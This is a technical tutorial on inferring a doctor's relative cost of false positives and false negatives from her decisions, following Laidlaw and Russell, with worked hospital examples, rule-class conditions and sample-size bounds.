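A busy emergency doctor may decide using only a patient's blood pressure and heart rate. Her decisions can be far from optimal, yet an observer who knows which evidence she uses can still infer how she weighs the two errors. Laidlaw and Russell describe such a doctor by a *rule class*, the set of decision rules she considers, and assume the observer knows this class. She picks the rule in it with the lowest average loss for her own $c$.

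This section's example is an invented hospital, simple enough to work through by hand. Each patient either has chest pain or doesn't, and has either a normal or an abnormal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Posterior probability $q(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and abnormal ECG | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Pain only | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Abnormal ECG only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
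| Neither | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Suppose the doctor looks only at pain. She can't tell the two groups with pain apart, so the risk she faces when a patient has pain is their average, weighted by how common they are:

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.8 + 0.3\times 0.2}{0.4} = 0.35.$$

For patients without pain, the same calculation gives a risk of $0.05/0.6 \approx 0.083$. She treats either of these two larger groups if its risk is at least $c$. If the record shows that she treats exactly the patients with pain, her $c$ lies between 0.083 and 0.35.

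With $c = 0.1$, the doctor's average loss is 0.071, compared with 0.041 if she made the best use of both pieces of evidence. The difference of 0.03 is three times the bound of 0.01 that left every value of $c$ possible in the hospital with few borderline patients. Knowing what kind of mistake the doctor makes can therefore be more useful than knowing that her mistakes are small.

The observer can also give her some advice without narrowing $c$ any further. Patients with only an abnormal ECG have a risk of 0.4, which is above every $c$ in the range, so she should treat them. She should stop treating patients with pain and a normal ECG only if her $c$ is above 0.2, and her decisions don't show whether it is.

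### Mistaking her for a perfect doctor

If the observer assumes the doctor uses all the evidence, the doctor's decisions imply contradictory bounds on $c$. She treats patients with only pain, whose risk is 0.2, so $c$ must be at most 0.2. She doesn't treat patients with only an abnormal ECG, whose risk is 0.4, so $c$ must be above 0.4. The observer therefore has to give up the assumption that the doctor is perfect.

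Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, apply similar reasoning to real emergency doctors deciding whether to test patients for a heart attack. The data cover 246,265 visits to one large hospital between 2010 and 2015. At a limit of $150,000 per year of life saved, 62% of the tests were not worth their cost. Doctors also failed to test many high-risk patients, a group 61% as large as the tested group. Being paid for each test would lower doctors' threshold for testing, which would explain the needless tests but not the missing ones. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model, both can occur together only if doctors misjudge the risks.

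They also found that the risk model that best predicts whom doctors test is much simpler than the one that best predicts the test results, and that doctors give too much weight to chest pain. They call this evidence suggestive. It makes it plausible that real doctors choose from a restricted class of rules, though giving chest pain too much weight is a different restriction from ignoring everything else.

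A wrong assumption about the class doesn't always produce a contradiction. Suppose another doctor looks only at the ECG. Her patients have a risk of 0.6 if it is abnormal and 0.0875 if it is normal, so with $c = 0.5$ she treats exactly those with an abnormal ECG. An observer who thinks she is perfect sees that she treats at risks of 0.4 and 0.8 but not at 0.02 or 0.2, and concludes that $c$ is between 0.2 and 0.4. This conclusion is wrong, even though her decisions are consistent with the observer's assumption. If her $c$ had been 0.3, the same assumption would have given a range that contained $c$ and was narrower than the range from the correct assumption.

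*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) finds the same unevenness in a related problem, where a robot infers what a person wants but is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Some of these errors are very damaging, while others do no harm on average.

### Which rule classes qualify

To extend the method beyond two groups of patients, Laidlaw and Russell need a condition on the rule class. They call a rule class *monotone* if, for any two rules in it, one gives "yes" wherever the other does. Formally, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", any two rules $h$ and $h'$ in the class must satisfy either $h(x) \ge h'(x)$ for every body of evidence $x$ or $h(x) \le h'(x)$ for every $x$.

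The four rules that use only pain don't form a monotone set, because "treat patients with pain" and "treat patients without pain" each treat patients the other does not. But "treat patients without pain" is not the best rule for any $c$, since those patients have the lower risk. Laidlaw and Russell therefore require monotonicity only of the *optimal subset* of the class, the rules that are best in the class for at least one value of $c$. Here those rules are "treat everyone", "treat patients with pain" and "treat no one", which form a monotone set.

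Two broad kinds of class are monotone. The first contains all the rules that use a fixed part of the evidence, such as blood pressure and heart rate. The best of these rules treat a patient when the risk given that part of the evidence is high enough, so raising the threshold can only remove patients from treatment. The second contains all the rules of the form "treat if the score $f(x)$ is at least $b$", for a fixed score $f$ and any cutoff $b$. The score can be a poor guide to risk. For example, a doctor might rank every patient with pain above every patient without it and use the ECG only to order patients within those two groups. Her class is still monotone, even though she reads all the evidence and gives pain too much weight.

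### The switch point of each patient

Suppose $c$ rises to $c'$. The doctor now considers a false positive worse than before and may switch from the rule $h_c$ to the rule $h_{c'}$. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this can only change decisions from "yes" to "no", and that among the cases that change, the share in which "yes" is correct lies between the two costs:

$$c \le P(\text{heart attack} \mid h_c \text{ treats and } h_{c'} \text{ does not}) \le c'.$$

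The proof considers the cases that the doctor treats at cost $c$ but leaves alone at cost $c'$. Let $s$ be the share of these cases that are heart attacks. Treating them rather than leaving them alone changes the expected loss by $c - s$ per case, just as it did for one patient with posterior probability $s$. At cost $c$ she could have left them alone by using $h_{c'}$, but she treats them, so $s$ is at least $c$. At cost $c'$ she could have treated them by using $h_c$, but she leaves them alone, so $s$ is at most $c'$.

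Monotonicity allows this comparison because it guarantees that all the changes go in the same direction. They can't all go from "no" to "yes". If they did, $s$ would have to be at most $c$, because she leaves those cases alone at $c$, and at least $c'$, because she treats them at $c'$. That is impossible when $c$ is smaller than $c'$.

Laidlaw and Russell state the lemma with strict inequalities, but their proof gives the weak ones shown here, and the strict version can fail when there are ties. If the doctor who looks only at pain has $c = 0.35$, she may treat patients with pain. At $c' = 0.5$ she treats no one, and the share of heart attacks among the patients who lose treatment is 0.35, equal to $c$.

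Since raising $c$ never turns a "no" into a "yes", each patient has a single value of $c$ at which the doctor's decision switches. Laidlaw and Russell call it the *induced posterior probability*:

$$q_{\mathcal H}(x) = \sup\{c : h_c(x) = 1\} = \inf\{c : h_c(x) = 0\},$$

with the value 0 for a patient she would never treat and 1 for one she would always treat. She treats the patient if $q_{\mathcal H}(x)$ is above her $c$ and doesn't if it is below. The observer can thus sort patients by $q_{\mathcal H}$ instead of $q$ and look for the switch, as with a perfect doctor. In the invented hospital, the values for three imperfect doctors are:

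| Patients | Looks only at pain | Looks only at the ECG | Ranks by pain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and abnormal ECG | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pain only | 0.35 | 0.0875 | 0.25 |
| Abnormal ECG only | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.083 | 0.0875 | 0.02 |

For the doctors who ignore part of the evidence, the induced posterior is the risk given the evidence they use. The doctor in the last column ranks patients with only pain above those with only an abnormal ECG, so she can't treat the second group without also treating the first. Treating only the first group would be best only if $c$ were both at most 0.2 and at least 0.4, which is impossible. She therefore treats both groups or neither, and the 0.25 is their combined risk, $(0.3\times 0.2 + 0.1\times 0.4)/0.4$.

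So this doctor never treats exactly the patients with pain, whatever her $c$. An observer whose records show treatment for exactly those patients can exclude her, even though the rule of treating exactly those patients belongs to her class.

### As few decisions as for a perfect doctor

Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions sufficient for a perfect doctor, $m \ge \log(2/\delta)/(p_c\,\varepsilon)$, is also sufficient for this doctor if $p_c$ is the density of *induced* posteriors near $c$. The proof is the same, except that the bands just above and below $c$ are defined by $q_{\mathcal H}$.

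The same formula applies, but $p_c$ is usually different because ignoring evidence moves the risks the doctor faces towards the average. Suppose a perfect doctor would face risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, while a doctor who uses only blood pressure and heart rate faces risks spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. The density in that range rises from 1 to 2.5. If the second doctor's $c$ is well inside the range, the observer needs only 30 decisions to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, compared with 74 for the perfect doctor. If her $c$ is 0.8, she treats no one, and the observer can learn only that $c$ is at least 0.7, however many decisions she makes.

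An imperfect doctor's decisions can reveal $c$ when a perfect doctor's would not. If a laboratory test removed all uncertainty, a perfect doctor would make the same decisions for every $c$. A doctor who never read the test and relied on heart rate would still be uncertain in some cases, and her decisions in those cases would depend on $c$.

The doctor in the invented hospital judges risk by pain alone and therefore faces only two levels of risk, so $c$ is only partially identified. It could lie anywhere from 0.083 to 0.35, and observing more patients wouldn't narrow that range.

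### When a costlier false positive leads to treatment

Laidlaw and Russell describe monotonicity as mainly a technical assumption. Without it, though, a patient may not have a switch point at all. Imagine three equally common patients, Ann with $q = 0.8$ and Bob and Carl with $q = 0.5$ each, and a doctor who considers only two rules, "treat Ann" and "treat Bob and Carl". Neither rule says "yes" wherever the other does. Added up over the three patients, the expected losses are

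$$\text{treat Ann: } 0.2c + 2\times 0.5(1-c) = 1 - 0.8c,$$

$$\text{treat Bob and Carl: } 0.8(1-c) + 2\times 0.5c = 0.8 + 0.2c.$$

The two are equal at $c = 0.2$. Below that the doctor treats Bob and Carl, and above it she treats Ann. Raising the penalty for false positives can therefore lead the doctor to treat Ann. The two definitions of Ann's induced posterior no longer agree, since the highest $c$ at which the doctor treats her is 1 and the lowest at which the doctor doesn't is 0. Ann's treatment is a sign that $c$ is high, so an observer who read it in the usual way, as a sign that $c$ is low, would be wrong.

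The decisions still bound $c$. If the doctor treats Ann, $c$ is at least 0.2, and if she treats Bob and Carl, it is at most 0.2. The observer only has to find the values of $c$ for which the observed rule is the best in the class. These values form a single interval, whether or not the class is monotone. Each rule's average loss is a straight line in $c$, so a rule that is best at two values of $c$ is also best at every value between them.

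The slope of each line is the share of patients treated minus the share who are having a heart attack. As $c$ rises, the best rule can only change to one with a smaller slope, so the total number of patients treated never goes up, although an individual patient can go from untreated to treated. In the example, the total falls from two to one.

The observer can no longer sort patients by a single number, so the proof of the sample size no longer holds. In a monotone class, one treated patient with an induced posterior just above $c$ rules out all higher values. In other classes, the decision for a patient may change from "yes" to "no" and back as $c$ rises, so seeing that patient treated can leave two separate ranges of possible values for $c$.

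Such classes can be less contrived than Ann's doctor. If a doctor adds up weighted pieces of evidence, her class is monotone when the weights are fixed, but not necessarily when she can change them along with the cutoff. *Nested support vector machines* addresses a similar problem in machine learning. Support vector machines are a standard method for learning yes/no rules from examples, and they can penalize one type of error more than the other. As the relative penalties change, the sets of cases that the learned rules classify as "yes" need not be nested, and the paper proposes a modified method that forces them to be.

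### A doctor who minimises a substitute for her loss

Support vector machines also minimise a different loss from the doctors described so far. The true loss depends only on whether a decision is right, so it jumps when a patient crosses the cutoff, which makes it hard to minimise by calculation. Learning programs usually minimise a smoother *surrogate loss* that also depends on how far the case is from the cutoff. A doctor might do something similar if errors in cases that had looked clear to her troubled her more than errors in close calls.

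Suppose the decision maker gives each patient a score $w$ and treats if it is at least zero. With a surrogate, a healthy patient contributes $c\,V(w)$ and a patient with a heart attack $(1-c)\,V(-w)$, where $V$ is a convex function that increases around zero. For a patient with posterior probability $q$, the expected surrogate loss is

$$(1-q)\,c\,V(w) + q\,(1-c)\,V(-w).$$

The second weight exceeds the first by $q - c$. If $q$ is above $c$, moving the score slightly above zero lowers the expected loss. Because $V$ is convex, no negative score can do as well, so the decision maker treats, as under the true loss. Laidlaw and Russell conclude that a perfect decision maker who minimises a surrogate of this kind leaves the same record as one who minimises the true loss, apart from ties. The usual surrogates, including the hinge, squared and logistic losses, meet the conditions.

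In the main text they present this as a general reason to set surrogates aside, but their appendix limits it. The argument assumes that the decision maker can choose each patient's score freely. Within a restricted class of rules, different losses may lead to different rules, so the result for known rule classes doesn't carry over in general. It does carry over to a doctor who looks only at pain and can freely choose a score for patients with pain and a score for the rest, because the same argument applies to her two groups, whose risks are 0.35 and 0.083.

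It can fail when the doctor chooses only a cutoff. Suppose she scores patients 0, 1 or 5 equally often, and their risks are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively. With $c = 0.5$ she should treat everyone who scores 1 or more. Suppose she instead chooses the cutoff that minimises a squared surrogate, $V(w) = (1+w)^2$, where $w$ is the score minus the cutoff. She then sets the cutoff at about 1.87 and treats only those who score 5. The squared loss penalises even a correct decision when the score is far from the cutoff, so the patients who score 5 pull the cutoff up. An observer who assumes that she minimises her true loss will put $c$ between 0.7 and 0.9.

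A richer class reduces the problem. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) studies the gap between the lowest average surrogate loss a class can achieve and the loss from choosing the best score separately for each case. For certain distributions, this gap is at most $\epsilon$ if the class contains a function within $\epsilon$ of the ideal one. But a small gap in loss doesn't guarantee a small error in $c$, for the same reason that small mistakes didn't guarantee one.

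### What the observer has to know

For a perfect doctor, the observer needs only the posterior probability of each patient in the record. For a doctor who looks only at pain, the observer also needs to know how common each kind of patient is, even with the true loss, because the 0.35 is a weighted average. In a hospital where only 10% of patients have pain alone and 70% have neither sign, the same four values of $q(x)$ give risks of 0.5 with pain and 0.068 without. The same decisions would then put $c$ between 0.068 and 0.5.

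These risks are hard to estimate for patients whom doctors don't test, since nobody finds out whether their arteries were blocked. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that filling in the missing results with predictions doesn't solve the problem, because doctors see things that aren't in the data. Their main model excludes ECG recordings because these were available for only some patients. Adding the recordings for those patients lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of them, including all the untested patients at the highest predicted risk. Some patients whom doctors seemed wrong not to test may therefore have looked less alarming in person than the main model's predictions suggested.

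In the thirty days after the visit, untested patients with a high predicted risk had serious heart problems at rates well above the thresholds in clinical guidelines. Some patients also happened to arrive during shifts when doctors tested more, and others during shifts when doctors tested less. Among high-risk patients, more testing reduced deaths over the following year by 34.7%. This is good evidence that doctors were missing real risk, but it relies on outcomes, which an observer with only a list of decisions doesn't have.

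Evidence missing from the record can also make a perfect doctor look imperfect. Suppose a doctor with $c = 0.3$ uses both pain and the ECG, but the hospital records only pain. She treats everyone with an abnormal ECG, so the observer sees her treat a quarter of the patients with pain and a sixth of the others. No rule that uses only pain could do this. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures such gaps by calculating how the recorded evidence would have to change for the choices to become perfectly predictable. In its experiments, these changes were proportional to how much evidence was missing, and missing evidence that didn't matter to the decision had little effect. But a doctor who decided partly at random would also be hard to predict, so an unpredictable record doesn't prove that evidence is missing.

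The observer must also know the rule class. Laidlaw and Russell call this a strong assumption, since an observer may well suspect that a doctor ignores some of the evidence but not know which parts.

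## A doctor whose ignored evidence is unknown

Suppose an observer suspects that a doctor uses only one of two test scores but doesn't know which. The observer then has to infer both which score she uses and how she weighs the two errors from the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell model this observer's knowledge as a *family* of rule classes, one for each possibility. The doctor uses the best rule for her own $c$ within one of these classes. A family could contain a class for every subset of the evidence, or for every way of combining the evidence into a weighted score.

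Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer cannot always find the class that fits the decisions and then infer $c$ as before, even with unlimited data. This is because the same rule can be the best in one class at one value of $c$ and the best in another class at a different value.

### Same treatment, opposite priorities

In the counterexample, each patient has two scores, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which always have the same sign, so on a graph the patients fill two squares that touch at the origin. One doctor uses only $x_1$ and has $c = 2/5$, and another uses only $x_2$ and has $c = 3/5$. Each doctor treats a patient when the score that doctor uses is at least zero. Since the signs always match, both doctors treat the same patients.

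Here is a simple set of risks that produces these two numbers. Let the patients spread evenly over the square where both scores lie between 0 and 1 and the square where both lie between −1 and 0, with

$$q(x) = \begin{cases} 0.35 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 & \text{if both scores are positive,}\\ 0.65 + 0.1\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 & \text{if both scores are negative.}\end{cases}$$

A doctor who sees only $x_1$ must average over $x_2$. When $x_1$ is positive, $x_2$ is 0.5 on average and adds 0.05, so the risk she faces is $0.4 + 0.5x_1$. When $x_1$ is negative, $x_2$ is −0.5 on average and subtracts 0.25, so the risk is $0.4 + 0.1x_1$. The same steps for a doctor who sees only $x_2$ give the second row of this table.

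| The doctor sees | Risk when the scores are positive | Risk when they are negative | Risk at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $x_1$ | $0.4 + 0.5x_1$ | $0.4 + 0.1x_1$ | 0.4 |
| Only $x_2$ | $0.6 + 0.1x_2$ | $0.6 + 0.5x_2$ | 0.6 |

With $c = 0.4$, the first doctor treats exactly the patients with $x_1 \ge 0$. With $c = 0.6$, the second treats exactly those with $x_2 \ge 0$. The first considers a missed heart attack 1.5 times as bad as a needless treatment, and the second reverses that ratio. Their records are identical, so the observer can't even tell which error the doctor thinks is worse.

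This hospital has plenty of borderline patients. The density of induced posteriors is at least 1 on both sides of each doctor's switch point, so 74 decisions would be enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, if the observer knew which score the doctor used. The observer can also rule out a doctor who makes the best use of both scores, because risks run from 0.35 to 0.95 in the positive square and from 0.05 to 0.65 in the negative one, so no cutoff on $q$ separates the two squares. If these three classes are the only possibilities, $c$ is partially identified but, unusually, can only be 0.4 or 0.6. The decision for a single patient with a positive $x_1$ and a negative $x_2$ would be enough to determine which, but no such patient ever comes to this hospital.

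### Minimum disagreement and MD-smoothness

To exclude such cases, Laidlaw and Russell first measure how closely one class can imitate a rule from another. The *minimum disagreement* between a rule $h$ and a set of rules $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ is the smallest share of cases on which $h$ differs from any rule in the set:

$$\mathrm{MD}(h, \tilde{\mathcal H}) = \inf_{\tilde h \in \tilde{\mathcal H}} P\big(h(X) \ne \tilde h(X)\big).$$

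In the two squares, the minimum disagreement between "treat if $x_1 \ge 0$" and the rules that use only $x_2$ is zero, because "treat if $x_2 \ge 0$" always gives the same decision.

The condition they impose concerns what happens when $c$ changes. Take the doctor's true class, and imagine that her cost parameter moved from $c$ to some other value $c'$. Her best rule would change from $h_c$ to $h_{c'}$. A rival class that could nearly imitate her old rule must also be able to nearly imitate her new one. Formally, write $\mathrm{opt}(\tilde{\mathcal H})$ for the rules in a class that are best for at least one value of the cost parameter. A family is *α-MD-smooth* at $c$ if every class in it has a monotone optimal subset and, for all classes $\mathcal H$ and $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ in the family and every $c'$ between 0 and 1,

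$$\mathrm{MD}\big(h_{c'}, \mathrm{opt}(\tilde{\mathcal H})\big) \le \big(1 + \alpha\,|c' - c|\big)\,\mathrm{MD}\big(h_c, \mathrm{opt}(\tilde{\mathcal H})\big),$$

where $h_c$ and $h_{c'}$ are the best rules in $\mathcal H$ at the two costs.

The bound is proportional to the minimum disagreement at the true $c$. With $\alpha = 10$, a change of 0.05 in $c$ may raise the minimum disagreement by up to half, from 2% of cases to 3%, or from 0.02% to 0.03%. If the minimum disagreement is zero at the true $c$, the bound is zero for every $c'$, so two classes whose best rules coincide at the true $c$ must also coincide at every $c'$.

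The two squares break this condition. If the first doctor's cost rises from 0.4 to 0.45, she treats only patients with $x_1 \ge 0.1$. No cutoff on $x_2$ matches this rule. The closest is still $x_2 \ge 0$, which differs from it for the 5% of patients with $x_1$ between 0 and 0.1. The minimum disagreement therefore rises from 0 to 0.05, which the condition doesn't allow for any α. The increase is gradual, since the minimum is only 0.01 at $c' = 0.41$. A condition that only limited the *added* disagreement to $\alpha|c'-c|$ would accept this family with $\alpha = 5$, and the observer would still be unable to choose between 0.4 and 0.6.

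The observer can still infer $c$ when two classes coincide. Suppose two machines record the same blood pressure, and the observer doesn't know which display the doctor reads. The two classes contain the same rules and have the same best rule at every $c$, so the minimum disagreement is always zero and the condition holds. The observer never learns which display the doctor reads, but both classes imply the same $c$.

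### From nearly the same rule to nearly the same cost

With this condition, Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can estimate $c$ without knowing the class. The observer looks for any class in the family and any cost $\hat c$ whose best rule agrees with every decision in the record. Let $p_c$ be the density of the doctor's induced posteriors near $c$, as before, except that it must now hold at every distance up to $\varepsilon$. Then $\hat c$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $c$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of decisions is of the order of

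$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{p_c},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures how rich the family is. It is the VC dimension of all its rules taken together, the largest number of patients for whom those rules can produce every possible pattern of "yes" and "no".

The proof starts from the fact that a rule agreeing with many decisions probably agrees with the doctor's rule on nearly all cases. Let $\eta$ be the share of cases on which the two rules differ. A small $\eta$ alone doesn't make $\hat c$ accurate, since in the two squares $\eta$ was zero and $\hat c$ could still be wrong by 0.2. The proof then compares what happens when both rules change a little.

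Suppose $\hat c$ is larger than $c$, and imagine raising the doctor's cost by $\varepsilon/2$. She then stops treating a group $A$ of patients. $A$ contains at least a share $p_c\varepsilon/2$ of all patients, and the lemma about monotone classes in the previous section implies that at most a fraction $c + \varepsilon/2$ of them are having heart attacks. By MD-smoothness, the fitted class contains a rule that differs from her new rule on at most a share $(1+\alpha\varepsilon/2)\eta$ of cases (or on a share as close to that as one likes). Switching from the fitted rule to this one removes a group $\hat A$ from treatment. $A$ and $\hat A$ differ only on cases where her original rule disagrees with the fitted rule or her new rule disagrees with the one that replaces it, which are at most a share $(2 + \alpha\varepsilon/2)\eta$ of all cases.

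The fitted rule is the best in its class at cost $\hat c$, and it treats $\hat A$ even though the class contains a rule that leaves $\hat A$ untreated. So at least a fraction $\hat c$ of $\hat A$ must be having heart attacks. But $\hat A$ is almost the same group as $A$, where the fraction is at most $c + \varepsilon/2$. The patients who belong to only one of the groups can account for only a limited gap, which gives

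$$\hat c - c \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{(2 + \alpha\varepsilon/2)\,\eta}{p_c\,\varepsilon/2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$ when

$$\eta \le \frac{p_c\,\varepsilon^2}{8 + 2\alpha\varepsilon}.$$

If $\hat c$ is smaller than $c$, one lowers the doctor's cost instead, and the argument runs the same way.

The two squares show why the middle step needs smoothness. When the first doctor's cost rises from 0.4 to 0.45, she drops the patients with $x_1$ between 0 and 0.1, of whom about 42.5% are having heart attacks. A doctor who uses only $x_2$ can't drop a similar group. Raising the cutoff on $x_2$ from 0 to 0.1 removes an equally large group, but nine tenths of those patients have $x_1$ above 0.1. Their average risk is 0.605, so we can't tell whether the costs are close by comparing the two groups.

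### Why the precision is squared

For a known class, the number of decisions the observer needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Here the number in the guarantee grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the observer compares two heart attack rates within a small group. The group makes up about $p_c\varepsilon/2$ of all patients. To estimate its heart attack rate to within $\varepsilon/2$, the number of patients the observer wrongly places in or out of the group must be at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the group's size, since in the worst case every misplaced patient is having a heart attack. Misplaced patients can therefore make up at most about $p_c\varepsilon^2/4$ of all patients.

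Laidlaw and Russell's own proof uses a fitted rule that differs from the doctor's on at most a fraction $p_c\varepsilon^2/36$ of cases, which is 1 in 14,400 when $p_c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. This accuracy is sufficient but not always necessary. The steps above allow a difference in 1 in 3,200 cases when α is small, and far larger errors would be acceptable for many particular families.

Still, anyone who relied on the theorem would need a very long record. A single wrong rule that differs from the doctor's on 1 case in 14,400 is consistent with $m$ random decisions with probability $(1 - 1/14{,}400)^m$, which falls to 5% after about 43,000 decisions. A whole family contains many wrong rules, and the observer has to exclude all of them at once. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026), a paper on inferring objectives from error-free choices, restates a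 standard result for rules that add up $d$ weighted features. In the worst case, any method needs a number of decisions proportional to $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\eta$ to learn such a rule to within an error of $\eta$. When $\eta$ is proportional to $p_c\varepsilon^2$, that number again grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. A much better guarantee for such families would therefore require a method that infers $c$ without first learning the doctor's rule so precisely.

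Such a method may exist. Laidlaw and Russell's lower bound for a perfect doctor, which grows with $1/(p_c\varepsilon)$, still applies, because a family may consist of just the class of all rules. For unknown classes they add a second lower bound, in which the number of decisions grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{p_c\,\varepsilon}.$$

So richer families require more decisions in the worst case, whatever method the observer uses. But the guarantee is larger than this lower bound by a factor of about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$, which is 80 for $d = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, ignoring constants. Halving the tolerated error doubles the number of decisions needed if that number scales like the lower bound, and quadruples it if it scales like the guarantee.

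### Subsets of the evidence

The richness of a family matters most when the doctor could be ignoring any part of a long medical record. Laidlaw and Russell show that for families of feature subsets the required number of decisions grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. One can see why by counting. The best rules in a monotone class form a sequence in which each treats everyone the next one treats. On $N$ patients, such a sequence can produce at most $N+1$ different patterns of treatment, so $K$ classes together produce at most $K(N+1)$. A standard bound in learning theory then limits the chance that some rule fits all $m$ decisions and yet differs from the doctor's on more than a share $\eta$ of cases. The chance is at most

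$$2K(2m+1)\,2^{-\eta m/2},$$

provided that $m$ is at least $8/\eta$. To keep this chance fixed as $K$ grows, $m$ has to increase only with $\log K$.

If the doctor uses at most three of 20 features, there are 1,351 possible subsets, and $\log K$ is 7.2. With 200 features, there are about 1.3 million subsets, and $\log K$ is 14.1, so ten times as many features only about doubles this term. Without a limit on how many features she uses, there would be $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features, and $\log K$ would grow in proportion to $n$.

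The family also has to be MD-smooth, and Laidlaw and Russell give one way to guarantee it. Suppose the doctor's rule differs from every best rule of every rival class on a share of at least $\zeta$ of cases, and the density of her induced posteriors is never above $M$. Moving $c$ to $c'$ changes her decisions on at most a share $M|c'-c|$ of cases, so it can't raise the minimum disagreement by more than that. Since the minimum disagreement was at least $\zeta$ to begin with,

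$$\mathrm{MD}\big(h_{c'}, \mathrm{opt}(\tilde{\mathcal H})\big) \le \left(1 + \frac{M}{\zeta}\,|c'-c|\right)\mathrm{MD}\big(h_c, \mathrm{opt}(\tilde{\mathcal H})\big),$$

and the family is smooth with $\alpha = M/\zeta$. For a doctor whose induced posteriors have a density of at most 2.5, and whose rule no rival class can match on more than 95% of cases, α is 50.

But the observer doesn't need the theorem when the classes are this far apart. A fitted rule that differs from the doctor's on less than a share $\zeta$ of cases must come from her class. The simpler argument for a known class then applies, and a disagreement below $p_c\varepsilon$ puts $\hat c$ within $\varepsilon$ of $c$. With $p_c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = \zeta = 0.05$, the two rules need only differ on fewer than 1 case in 20. By the bound above, about 1,100 decisions are enough for this with the 1,351 subsets. For a disagreement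 below 1 case in 14,400, the same bound would call for about 1.1 million.

The practical question about feature subsets is how large $\zeta$ is. It will be small if some feature hardly affects the risk, because a doctor who ignores that feature treats nearly the same patients as one who uses it. A small $\zeta$ may not matter much in that case, since the two classes often imply nearly the same $c$. It does matter when the features are strongly related but carry different information about risk, as the two scores did in the two squares. Medical measurements are often related in this way, since a sick patient tends to have many abnormal results at once.

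### Weightings of the evidence

In the family of all weightings, the observer knows that the doctor treats patients whose weighted sum of features is above some cutoff, but doesn't know the weights. Each set of weights, with all its possible cutoffs, forms a monotone class. Here $\zeta$ is zero because weights only slightly different from the doctor's lead to nearly the same decisions, but the proportional condition can still hold.

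Take two test scores that are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Represent the doctor's weights by an arrow on the graph of the two scores, and a rival's by another arrow at a small angle $\theta$ to it, in radians. If the doctor treats patients whose weighted score is at least $b$ (with the weights scaled so that the weighted score is also standard normal), the smallest disagreement the rival can achieve is about

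$$0.8\,\theta\,\varphi(b),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At $b = 1$ this is $0.19\,\theta$, and at $b = 0$ it is $0.32\,\theta$. A fall in $c$ that moves the doctor's cutoff from 1 to 0 therefore raises the minimum disagreement by about 65%, whether the angle is a tenth of a radian or a thousandth. That is the proportional behaviour that MD-smoothness requires.

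This family avoids the problem of the two squares because there are patients all along the line where the doctor switches from "no" to "yes". If a rival tilts that line, some patients end up on the wrong side wherever the cutoff is. In the two squares, the doctors' lines were at right angles but met patients only at the point where the squares touch, so both doctors made the same decision for each patient. So whether an observer can separate weights from costs depends on the hospital's patients as well as the doctor.

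### What an observer can check

MD-smoothness at the true $c$ depends on a number the observer does not know, but an observer who knows the joint distribution of evidence and heart attacks, as Laidlaw and Russell assume, can compute minimum disagreements for every class and every value of $c$. A more direct check is to list every combination of class and cost whose best rule fits the whole record. If the doctor's class is in the family and her decisions contain no slips, the true $c$ is always on the list, so a narrow range of costs on the list means a precise estimate, whether or not the family is smooth.

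For example, patients at the hospital from the previous section may have chest pain, an abnormal ECG, both or neither. The observer now allows for a doctor who uses only one of these signs, both or neither.

| Patients treated | Classes that fit | Range of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All four | 0 to 0.19 |
| Those with pain | Pain only | 0.083 to 0.35 |
| Those with an abnormal ECG | ECG only, or both signs | 0.0875 to 0.6 |
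| Those with either sign | Both signs | 0.02 to 0.2 |
| Those with pain and an abnormal ECG | Both signs | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| No one | All four | 0.19 to 1 |

In three of the rows, the decisions identify the class, so the observer learns as much about $c$ as one who knew the class from the start. When the doctor treats exactly the patients with an abnormal ECG, the observer can't rule out any value of $c$ that fits a doctor who looks only at the ECG.

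Any pattern that isn't in the table, such as treating only patients with neither sign, would show that the family is wrong, but a pattern that is in the table doesn't show that the family is right. *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models* (2022), a study of inferring the settings behind a planner's choices, reports simulations in which wrong settings predicted every decision of a producer who buys electricity and keeps a stock of goods. In one case, the constraints of the problem stopped the stock from falling below 50, and the algorithm inferred that the producer wanted a safety stock of 50, although the true figure was lower. In another, once the producer's aversion to risk passed a certain level, they bought all their electricity on a fixed contract, so every higher level of aversion led to the same purchases. The wrong settings could have failed to predict decisions in a plant with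 different constraints, just as an observer who confuses the two doctors in the two squares will mispredict their decisions in a hospital where the scores can have opposite signs.

Not knowing which of two explanations applies makes the estimate worse, even when they don't produce exactly the same behaviour. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024), a study of people's costs and beliefs in perceptual tasks, considers someone who aims at a target and tends to fall short. They may expect targets to be close, or mind overshooting more than undershooting. In one simulation, overshooting was about 2.4 times as costly as undershooting. The method's range of plausible values included the true ones, but also values that attributed more of the shortfall to the belief and less to the cost, or the reverse. Across 100 simulated datasets, the average squared error was larger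 when both the belief and the cost were unknown than when only one was.

### Slips

The theorem also assumes that the doctor always applies her rule correctly. If she once forgets to treat a patient with an obvious heart attack, there may be no rule in the family that fits the whole record, in which case the observer has to choose the rule with the fewest mismatches.

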